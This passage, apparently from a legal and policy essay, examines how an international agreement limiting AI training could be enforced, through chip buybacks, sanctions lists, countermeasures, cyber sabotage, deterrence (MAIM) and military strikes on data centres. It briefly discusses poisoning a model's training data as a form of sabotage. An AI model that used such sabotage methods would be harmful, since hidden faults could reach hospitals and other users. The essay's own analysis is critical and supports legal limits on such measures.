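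Paying owners also makes enforcement easier, because people have less reason to hide chips they can sell. In 1996 and 1997, Australia bought back about 650,000 newly banned guns and paid for them with a small temporary tax. An AI law could offer owners a similar choice:

> An owner who declares a cluster within 60 days may move it at public expense or sell it to the government at its market value on the day before the government announced the agreement. If inspectors find a cluster after 120 days, its owner receives no payment unless the owner had good reason to believe the rule did not apply.

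The valuation date matters because the agreement itself would push chip prices down. If it became illegal to use large numbers of H100s for training, a chip that cost $31,000 might soon be worth a fraction of that. An owner compensated at the later price would bear part of the cost of a regime that benefits everyone else.

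## Sanctions on people and on whole countries

A government can order a company in its jurisdiction to switch off its chips, but it usually uses sanctions to put pressure on a researcher who has moved abroad or a state building a forbidden data centre. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues recommends sanctions before any use of force, and its Executive Council may "call for sanctions" against a party that breaks the rules. The draft sets out no procedure for the people the sanctions would affect.

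### How the UN listed suspected terrorists

Listing means naming a person, company or state as a target of sanctions. The UN's terrorism list shows what can go wrong when governments build a listing system in a hurry. A committee of all fifteen Security Council members has run the list since 1999. The list first covered the Taliban and then Al-Qaida as well, and it grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001.

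A listing began when a government proposed a name. Some early entries gave so little detail that a bank could not tell the target from someone with the same name. Until 2005, the Council did not require the proposing government to state its case in writing. Even after that, committee members often saw only a summary, because intelligence services would not share what they had.

Committee members then had 48 hours to object. Silence counted as consent, and the committee did not hear from the person concerned. Every UN member state had to freeze that person's money and refuse them entry or transit. Until December 2002, the rules had no general exception for food, rent or medicine. In 2010 Lord Hope of the UK Supreme Court wrote that people under Britain's version of these sanctions were "effectively prisoners of the state".

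Getting off the list was harder than getting on it. At first only a government could request removal, which didn't help people whose own government had proposed listing them. From 2006 people could apply to a UN office themselves, but removal still required all fifteen members to agree, so any one of them could block it without giving a reason.

The committee did not warn people beforehand because a suspect who gets a warning can move money abroad in minutes. That does not explain why many of them still had not been given any evidence to answer years later.

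### Three court cases

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties prevail over its duties under any other treaty. Those Charter duties include carrying out the Security Council's decisions, so governments argued that no court could use a human rights treaty to review a listing.

The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, on its sanctions list in October 2001. The EU copied the list into a regulation and froze his assets without showing him any evidence. A lower EU court dismissed his challenge in 2005, ruling that it could review a Security Council decision only against the few rules that no state may ever break, such as the ban on torture.

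In September 2008 the European Court of Justice (2008) overturned that ruling and annulled the regulation as far as it applied to Kadi and to Al Barakaat, a foundation that had sued alongside him. The Court agreed that the EU did not have to warn him before the first freeze. But it held that the EU had violated his rights to defend himself, to go to court and to keep his property by telling him nothing afterwards.

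The Court avoided Article 103 by treating the EU regulation as separate from the UN decision behind it. It held that no treaty could override the EU's own constitutional principles, which include fundamental rights, and did not question the Charter's rank in international law. This protected Kadi, but EU governments would have broken their duties under the Charter if they had released his money while he was still on the UN list.

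The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on its list. He sued again and won in 2013. The Court held that the EU must be able to substantiate at least one of its reasons, and that judges may examine secret evidence to check. Most of the reasons were specific enough, but the EU had no evidence to support them. By then the UN had taken Kadi off its own list, after almost eleven years.

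Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. After the UN put him on a sanctions list in November 2001, Switzerland stopped him from crossing its territory. He could not leave the enclave without permission, even to see a doctor in Italy, and the Swiss authorities refused several of his requests. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005, but Switzerland did not tell the UN committee until 2009.

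The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nada in 2012. It found that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the sanctions but had not used it. For example, Switzerland could have reported the closed investigation sooner. Switzerland had therefore not shown that it had tried to reconcile its duties under the two treaties, so the Court did not have to decide which treaty prevailed.

Such freedom was harder to find in the case of Khalaf Al-Dulimi. The Security Council believed he had managed money for Saddam Hussein's secret services, and he held assets in Switzerland through a Panamanian company. Resolution 1483 (2003) required states to freeze such assets and immediately transfer them to a fund for rebuilding Iraq. Swiss courts checked that his name was on the list and refused to examine the matter further.

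In 2016 the European Court ruled that Switzerland had violated Al-Dulimi's right to a court. It presumed that the Security Council does not intend to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. Since the resolution didn't expressly forbid judges to check whether a listing was arbitrary, the Court held that Switzerland could have complied with both the UN Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. That is a generous reading of an order to transfer the money immediately, and Judge Angelika Nussberger dissented because she thought the text did not support it. If the Security Council ever expressly excluded court review, the European Court would have to decide which treaty prevails, a question it has avoided twice.

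Article 103 would not protect sanctions under the MIRI draft in the same way, because the Executive Council is not a UN body. A German court could review an AI listing like any other act of its government. A conflict with the Charter would arise only if the coalition persuaded the Security Council to adopt the sanctions, a step the draft also recommends before the use of force.

### What the UN Ombudsperson can and cannot do

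In December 2009, under pressure from these lawsuits, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, normally interviews the person and sends the committee a report. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after a fixed period unless all fifteen committee members vote to keep the person on the list or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

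This made removal much easier. If each of the fifteen governments independently had a 95% chance of wanting to keep a name on the list, the chance that all of them would want to is only 46%. Governments do not decide independently, but a single ally can no longer keep someone on the list by objecting to removal in the committee.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025, according to its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee had decided 105 of them after a full review, granting 72 and refusing 33. The successful petitions removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. The 69% success rate suggests that many listings were out of date or had little evidence behind them from the start, though people with hopeless cases may not apply.

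The Ombudsperson considers only whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list today, and does not review the original decision. The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) acknowledges that a listed person "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". The Office cannot make governments answer, and in two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven states never replied. It had 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information. Where none of these applies, it depends on what a government chooses to share.

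Even a successful request is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's took 14 months, from June 2023 to August 2024. In another case, the Office could not afford to travel to interview the petitioner on time, and the committee extended the deadline by two months.

The Office is also fragile. Its mandate expires on 17 June 2027 unless the Security Council renews it (United Nations, *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, 2024). Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, told the committee that existing arrangements did not fully guarantee the Office's independence, though he said nobody had ever tried to influence a case (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2023). He resigned with effect from October 2025. After an earlier Ombudsperson left, the post was still empty in February 2018 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018).

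People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. They include the Taliban, whom the Security Council moved to a separate list in 2011 (United Nations, 2024). Powerful people can get off a list faster. In 2025 the Security Council itself delisted Syria's transitional president and interior minister, and delegates welcomed the vote as helping the country's economic recovery, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*.

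### Listing an AI researcher

The MIRI draft gives individuals less protection than the UN does now. Only a party can raise a concern under its dispute procedure. The draft requires the Executive Council to review every act of sabotage or force, but doesn't require it to review sanctions. An engineer put on a sanctions list because of a mistaken report would have to rely on the courts of whichever country had frozen their account.

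A national sanctions list can do great damage on its own. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. He told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. An AI researcher on an American list could lose email, cloud storage and bank cards even in a country whose government had no complaint against them.

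Officials may also be tempted to list people because listing is easier than prosecution. They can freeze someone's money indefinitely without proving a crime, on the theory that a freeze is a precaution and not a punishment. In 2010 an EU court questioned whether that theory still held for Kadi, whose funds had been frozen for nearly ten years. The same doubt would apply to freezes under an AI regime meant to last for decades.

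Freezing an individual engineer's savings would rarely stop a project anyway, since the engineer could still write code. It would do more good to freeze the accounts of the company that pays for the electricity, or of an investor who knowingly funds it. For the remaining cases, a drafter could write:

> A Party may list a person only on specific evidence that the person knowingly took part in or paid for a prohibited activity. It may freeze assets without warning, but must give the person its reasons and the unclassified evidence within seven days. The person may always pay for food, housing, medical care and a lawyer. A listing ends after one year unless the Party shows on current evidence that it is still needed. A court may annul a listing at any time.

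A person on several lists would still have to sue in several countries. The agreement could ease this by requiring the other parties to reconsider their own listings of that person within 30 days whenever one country's court annuls a listing.

### Answering a state's breach

Many sanctions on states need no special legal justification. A government can usually refuse visas, cancel aid or stop selling chips, unless a trade agreement or another treaty forbids it. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

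A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes in response to another state's breach of international law. Suspending an aviation agreement or freezing a central bank's reserves could qualify. The main statement of the rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as customary law.

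Before taking a countermeasure, a state must normally ask the other state to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if that is necessary to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, end when the other state complies, and be as reversible as possible, so freezing a state's money fits these rules much better than spending it.

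No countermeasure may affect "obligations for the protection of fundamental human rights". This prohibition is absolute, so a coalition could not justify blocking insulin by pointing to the risk of extinction. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote in 1997 that people do not lose their basic rights because their leaders have broken international law.

Usually only the injured state may take countermeasures. But the Commission also treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others, and its commentary gives a disarmament treaty as an example. An AI cap would fall under the same rule, because one party's secret training run would undermine the other parties' reason for holding back. If France broke the cap, both Brazil and the United States could take countermeasures.

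A state that never joined the agreement does not break it by training a large model, so the coalition could not take countermeasures on that ground. It would be limited to retorsion or going to the Security Council. Some lawyers would argue that building superintelligence violates a duty owed to the whole world, but no court has recognised such a duty. The International Law Commission also left open whether states that are not themselves injured may take countermeasures. Western governments may have strengthened the case for allowing this when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

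The MIRI draft says when sabotage and military action must stop, but it has no such rule for sanctions. A drafter should add that sanctions end once inspectors confirm that the violation has stopped, because a government has little reason to give up its chips if the sanctions will continue regardless.

### What broad sanctions do to civilians

The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq from 1990 to 2003. A 1999 UNICEF survey suggested that child deaths had more than doubled in government-controlled areas, which led to a famous estimate of 500,000 extra deaths. Later surveys found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded from this that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the UNICEF survey.

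The estimate was probably wrong, but the sanctions did serious harm in other ways. They wiped out salaries and savings and kept out parts for water and power systems. A programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine began only in December 1996. Governments on the sanctions committee could still block individual purchases that might have military uses, and by 2002 they were holding up about $5 billion of goods. AI chips would cause the same arguments, since a chip used to read X-rays can also be used to train a model.

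American sanctions on Iran always allowed sales of medicine, but that did not ensure that patients got it. After the United States tightened the sanctions in 2018, the Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped sending Iran special dressings for a painful skin disease. Banks and suppliers often refuse lawful business with a sanctioned country because the possible fines far exceed the small profit.

In December 2022 the Security Council tried to fix part of this with Resolution 2664, which lets aid groups and the companies that serve them provide money, goods or services for humanitarian work or basic human needs without violating UN asset freezes. The resolution would help very little under an AI regime, because it applies to asset freezes and withholding chips is a trade restriction. It also mainly covers the UN and recognised aid organisations, so an ordinary public hospital buying its own software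 would not qualify.

The suffering that sanctions cause may also achieve little. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted at least partial success in about a third of 204 uses of economic sanctions. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier re-examined 40 of the successes they claimed and accepted only five. Sanctions also take months or years to work, while a large data centre can finish a forbidden run in little more than a day, so they are more useful against a state that is still building its data centre.

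### Hospitals, banks and schools

Cutting off AI services would hurt a country within hours, whereas cutting off chips would hurt it gradually as equipment wore out. A coalition that wanted more pressure could do both, by also stopping non-parties from renting monitored chips.

| User | If AI services stop | If chip sales stop for years | Exemption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Doctors lose software that flags strokes on scans and writes up notes | Scanners and servers go without replacement parts | Existing medical models, medical devices and spare parts |
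| Bank | Fraud checks get worse and more payments wait for staff | Old computers become easier to hack | Fraud detection, payment systems and security updates |
| School | Pupils lose tutoring and translation, and blind pupils lose image descriptions | Laptops become scarce | Education services, phones and personal computers |

Someone could abuse these exemptions to evade the cap. Four H100s in one hospital would need eight years to complete a 10^24 FLOP run. But if a government let 500 hospitals buy four each and then collected the chips, it would have 2,000 and could finish the run in six days. The coalition should therefore let hospitals rent large amounts of computing power in monitored data centres and sell them only the small chips inside medical devices. Patients' records would then leave the country, so the data centre should process them in a sealed cluster where neither the American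 nor the Chinese government could read them.

The Iranian experience shows that the exemptions also have to protect the companies that rely on them:

> Sanctions under this agreement do not apply to food, medicine, medical devices, phones, personal computers or security updates. Hospitals, banks and schools may use existing AI models in monitored data centres, and any new limit on AI services applies to them only after 90 days. A company that relies in good faith on these exemptions commits no offence. Before sanctions begin, the coalition names at least one bank that will handle exempt payments.

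European governments set up a payment company called INSTEX in 2019 to keep trade with Iran going after banks had pulled out. It completed one transaction before the governments closed it in 2023. A coalition would be more likely to succeed if it signed up a bank to handle payments while the target country still had ordinary access to the financial system.

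## Sabotage and military force

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a state take protective action, such as hacking an AI project or bombing a data centre, if sanctions fail or would take too long. The target country need not have joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that a state may have to strike first because superintelligence would be a large and fast-moving threat.

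The attacking state needs "credible evidence" of current or imminent activities aimed at building superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

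The Council may recommend an attack, but any party can also act alone without prior approval. If the United States attacked, the Council could not find against it without an American vote, because the Council decides by consensus.

The evidence requirement is also weaker than it looks, because Article II's assumption about aims means that even the hospital group that miscounted its FLOP could meet the first condition for an air strike. Attacking the group would still be unnecessary and disproportionate, but the drafters should state that the assumption never applies to Article XII.

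Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit. They state it explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better, and because doing so lets them set limits on the use of force. This is reasonable, but a treaty cannot make an attack lawful just by calling it self-defence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a similar threat without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Those states would therefore disable the rival's project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have little reason to start one.

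According to MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and corrupted models and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat of sabotage deters only if each side can see what the other is building and stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that this form of deterrence fails partly because its red lines are unclear and nobody can monitor them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to stabilise the threat. An agreement with inspectors would help, because it is much easier to tell whether a training run has passed 10^24 FLOP than whether a project has become threatening.

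Deterrence also gets more dangerous as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learn to block cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only deterrent left is the threat of missile strikes.

Missile strikes might not even delay a country for long. Suppose its computing capacity is tripling every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If its chip suppliers survive and deliver on schedule, the country is back to its earlier capacity in about seven months. An attacker who wanted a longer delay would have to bomb the chip factories or keep attacking, and either would look much more like a war.

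The UN Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be, so a state may threaten to bomb a rival's data centre only if the bombing itself would be legal.

### Is building an AI an armed attack?

A state may use force in another country only if that country consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force.

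Training a model on one's own territory does not look like an armed attack. In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen considered American options against Chinese AI and concluded that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering ordinary competition rather than superintelligence, so a government could still argue that their conclusion does not apply to superintelligence.

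Most governments and scholars accept that a state can defend itself just before an attack begins. The classic test comes from an 1837 British raid on the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The test requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

Since the September 2001 attacks, some lawyers have preferred to ask whether a state has reached its last chance to defend itself. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, sets out this test in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025). A state may strike first only if the enemy is committed to attacking and able to do so, and if by waiting the state would lose its chance to mount an effective defence. A strike that fails any of these conditions is "preventive" and needs the Security Council's permission.

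| Question | Iran's nuclear programme, June 2025 | A secret superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| Has the state committed itself to attacking? | Its leaders had called for Israel's destruction, but lawyers disagree about what that proves | Perhaps, if a government plans to use the AI against rivals; no, if a company hopes to cure diseases |
| Can it attack? | It had no nuclear weapon, but the head of the IAEA put it months away from one | Nobody knows until the system exists |
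| Is this the last chance to stop it? | Doubtful, since the next talks with the United States were two days away | Possibly, since 10,000 H100s can finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 28 hours |

An attacker's case is strongest on the last question and weakest on the first. Scher and colleagues mainly fear an AI that nobody controls, and a developer who accidentally causes a disaster has not launched an armed attack.

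International law has a separate excuse for emergencies, called "necessity", which can excuse a breach in the face of a grave and imminent danger. Lawyers now treat Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker stranded off Cornwall, as an example. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the shore, and no state protested. But necessity cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggressive force as one. Burning an abandoned ship is also very different from bombing a working data centre in a foreign city.

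A government might argue that the threat of extinction should relax the test. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at Sheffield, cites principles under which the likely scale of the harm helps decide whether an attack is imminent (*Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, Articles of War, 2025). Schmitt would also give a state more leeway when its existence is at stake.

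Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at Amsterdam, rejects such a broad reading of self-defence in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) because he thinks it would make self-defence "virtually synonymous with preventive war". For AI, the broad reading would also justify force against the coalition's own founders. Several American companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, so China could use the same argument to justify bombing a data centre in Texas today.

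### Two attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel claimed self-defence, on the grounds that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council "strongly" condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq deserved compensation. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record.

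The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspectors, and the IAEA had reported that the inspections were working satisfactorily. The raid may also have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed.

States were much more divided over Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations, and the next day Israel attacked nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The United States told the Security Council that it was defending Israel and American citizens, and that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith.

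At the Council's emergency meeting, China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria and others questioned or rejected the American claim, and only Israel clearly supported it. But Just Security noted that France and Germany had reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Council never condemned the attacks, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

Lawyers disagreed as well. Tsagourias considered the Israeli attack lawful, while Gill thought neither country had acted in self-defence. Schmitt found a plausible case on each side. Middle East Eye reported that Marko Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal". In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Federica D'Alessandra writes that the state using force must show that the threat is imminent.

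The reactions to the two cases suggest that a powerful state can now get away with a preventive strike more easily than Israel could in 1981, but they do not show that the law has changed. As Gill explains, the law would change only if nearly all states accepted a new exception to the ban on force, and silence or expressions of "understanding" do not count as acceptance.

The strikes on Iran also interrupted inspections. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the IAEA could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to Middle East Eye, Milanovic saw no imminent Iranian attack "even on the broadest possible understanding" of imminence.

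A coalition that bombed a monitored data centre would also risk losing track of the surviving chips. Other countries might stop declaring their clusters, because a nervous government could see a register that the United States and China can read in full as a list of targets.

India and Pakistan found a partial answer to this problem. Under an agreement they signed in 1988, they exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January and promise not to attack them. An AI agreement could include a similar promise:

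> No Party attacks or sabotages a declared site while inspectors have the access this agreement requires. No Party uses the register of clusters to choose military targets.

### Can a state agree in advance to an attack?

A state can invite foreign forces to fight on its territory, as Iraq did against Islamic State in 2014. Article XII would go much further, because each party would accept in advance that any other party might attack it, at a time and place it did not choose.

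Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. A treaty that gave members a general licence to bomb each other could be challenged on that ground, especially if the targeted government objected at the time of the attack. Supporters could cite the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. However, Article XII lets a single rival decide to use force, while the African Union requires a collective decision by its members.

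When a single state can decide whether to use force, an intervention can turn into a long occupation, as it did in Cyprus. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece or Turkey might act to restore its constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup, and its troops are still there. Article XII forbids permanent occupation, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it had complied.

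Narrower consent would be much safer legally. A party could agree that if inspectors prove a violation at a named data centre, the Technical Body may cut the centre's network links or switch off its chips. Nobody would need to use force, and a court could examine the terms beforehand.

A state that has not joined the treaty, or has left it, keeps its right not to be attacked. The parties' promise not to call an attack aggression would bind only themselves. If the coalition bombed such a state without a valid claim of self-defence or a UN mandate, that state could lawfully fight back, and its allies could help.

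### What a Security Council mandate would change

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise force against any "threat to the peace", even if there has been no armed attack. It has interpreted that phrase broadly, and in 2014 applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A mandate would therefore make it unnecessary to decide whether building a superintelligence counts as an armed attack, and it could also authorise force against states that are not parties to the regime.

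In remarks quoted in iranians.global's *Expert Opinions*, Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, argued that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused, he reasoned, there would be time to try something else. There is less time when a training run takes a day, but building a large data centre takes months, so the coalition could usually ask for a conditional mandate before the chips were running.

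The veto is a bigger obstacle. The Council could authorise an attack on a data centre in a small country, but not on one in the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France without that country's agreement. A mandate would therefore be hardest to get against the states most able to build superintelligence.

A mandate also needs firm limits. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO kept bombing until rebels had overthrown the government. Russia and China, which had let the resolution pass, accused NATO of exceeding it. They would probably insist on something narrower for AI:

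> If the host still refuses to admit inspectors on the stated date, the named states may disable the AI chips at the named site but may not attack anything else. This authority ends after 30 days, or earlier if inspectors confirm that the chips are off.

### Sabotage that falls short of force

Corn and Jensen think that most cyber sabotage does not amount to force. They give the example of "data poisoning", or secretly corrupting the data a model learns from. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a harder case because it caused physical damage. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, although no state has officially said so.

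| Operation | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Copying a data centre's logs | Espionage, which international law does not generally forbid |
| Corrupting data to slow a training run | Probably not force, but perhaps unlawful intervention |
| Overheating thousands of chips until they fail | Probably force |
| Cutting a city's power to stop its data centre | Almost certainly force if people die |

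Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other on matters each is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen believe carefully designed operations could avoid breaking it. That is plausible if the aim is only to stay ahead of a competitor. An operation under Article XII would be harder to defend, because it would aim to force another government to give up its AI programme. Some governments also think hacking computers on their territory violates their sovereignty, whatever the purpose.

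If a party breaks the agreement, the coalition could defend non-forcible sabotage against it as a countermeasure. Parties could also consent in advance to such sabotage with less legal risk than to bombing, because a state can waive the ban on intervention more easily than the ban on the use of force. Non-forcible sabotage between parties therefore has the firmest legal basis of any part of Article XII.

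Sabotage that poisons training data could make AI more dangerous. A developer who did not notice the poisoned data might finish the model and sell hospitals a product with hidden faults. A non-proliferation agreement should allow operations that stop a training run but forbid those that secretly change what a model learns.

### What an attacker may hit

Once fighting starts, a second set of rules, the law of armed conflict, applies to both sides, regardless of who was right to begin. These rules cover which buildings and people an army may attack.

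These rules were tested on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to services including banking and food delivery apps. Iranian state television said Iran had attacked "to identify the role" of the sites in supporting enemy forces. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran a few days later.

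An army may attack only "military objectives" and people who are fighting. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that a data centre that processes military intelligence or runs military AI would qualify. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the particular building has to serve the military or be almost certain to do so in future.

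Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt about a building's use must treat it as civilian. The Iranian broadcast seemed to describe bombing data centres to find out what they were for, which this rule forbids. There is no public evidence that any army used the Gulf sites. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the attacks were unlawful if no army used the sites or would use them. Moffet and Travers go further and call the attacks probable war crimes.

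Cloud computing makes such doubts hard to resolve. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that providers move work between sites and that outsiders can't see which site is doing what. A centre that handled military data one day may hold only shopping records the next.

Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. Suppose a building has 20 server halls, and the army uses one while hospitals and banks use the rest. The whole building can then become a lawful target, but lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of the other 19 halls:

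- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective. Their commanders would not count the civilian servers inside it as civilian damage.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count them. If their loss was excessive compared with the military advantage, the attack would be illegal. The attacker would also have to consider a milder method, such as hacking the one military hall.

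Under both views, an attacker must count people inside and nearby, as well as any patients it expects to die when hospital systems fail. The ICRC's view fits data centres better, because the civilian halls may be far more important than the military one. Even that view may not protect the data. Articles of War's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* describes a continuing dispute over whether data is an "object". If it isn't, losing a hospital's records may not count as damage.

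### A forbidden model with no military use

Suppose a company in a non-party state is training a model at ten times the 10^24 FLOP limit. The company hopes to sell the model to drug companies, and the state's army is not involved. A coalition member is already at war with that state for other, lawful reasons.

The data centre breaks the coalition's rules, but it is still a civilian building because it contributes nothing to military action and destroying it would bring no military advantage. Bombing it would therefore be illegal, though the MIRI draft recommends attacking this kind of target as a last resort. A Security Council mandate to stop the project would not normally change that, because forces acting under a mandate must also follow the law of armed conflict.

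An army may bomb a missile factory before any missile is finished. By the same reasoning, the coalition could justify attacking the model as a weapon under construction if officials had evidence that the government meant to use it in war. This reasoning fails for the drug company, because a future military use must be more than a guess.

The coalition also could not rely on the number of lives at stake. A commander may weigh civilian harm only against the "concrete and direct military advantage" of an attack. Preventing extinction may be far more important than winning a battle, but it is not a military advantage in that sense. The rule therefore stops the coalition from using 80 million expected lives to justify civilian harm, but it also excludes the danger from the assessment even if the danger is real.

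A cyber operation that pauses the training run without damaging anything is the best way to fill that gap. States disagree about whether such an operation counts as an "attack", so it would be far easier to justify than a missile strike. If the operation failed, the coalition would have to ask states to change the law or admit to breaking it.

Article XII requires parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Existing law is stricter, since it forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm even if the mission requires it. The drafters should also correct this, by replacing the phrase with a commitment to obey the law of armed conflict in full.

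Governments can reduce the danger in advance. Moffet and Travers want them to keep military computing in separate buildings, just as they should keep ammunition factories out of residential areas. An AI regime could require this for every new monitored data centre. Moving military computing out of older centres would take longer, because armies now depend on commercial cloud providers.

### Scientists and engineers

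Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists over many years, including in the June 2025 attacks. The laws of war allow an army to attack scientists who belong to the enemy's armed forces, but civilian scientists only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, weapons research generally does not count as taking a direct part.

Tsagourias disagrees in the case of leading nuclear scientists, arguing that their expertise is so hard to replace that building a bomb makes them direct participants in hostilities. This would be a bad rule for AI, because the researchers who are hardest to replace would become the most attractive targets. It also doesn't fit the work most of them do, since someone training a general model isn't working for either side in a war.

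Outside war, killing a researcher to stop a project would almost certainly violate the right to life, which permits lethal force only against an immediate threat. Article XII mentions hardware, facilities and other assets but does not expressly protect people. It should forbid protective actions aimed at anyone because of their research. Researchers also need a warning to leave before any attack on their workplace, unless the warning would let the project escape the attack.

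### The school in Minab

An attacker can formally comply with all these rules and still hit the wrong building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Other casualty figures differ somewhat.

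American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, citing American media, reported in September that an American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some officers had expected Maven, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system, to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

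It is still unclear how much the AI contributed. These findings come from officials describing an internal review that the Pentagon has not published, and the findings also blame old images and staff cuts. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that commanders had not yet ordered a review that normally follows such a mistake. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). By October, the Pentagon planned to hold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

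The outdated record would have been dangerous with or without AI, and outdated records would be a worse problem for data centres. A school takes months to build, but a cloud company can replace a forbidden training run with hospital software in minutes, and satellite images would not show the change. A register of clusters that governments update every 90 days would not show it in time either.

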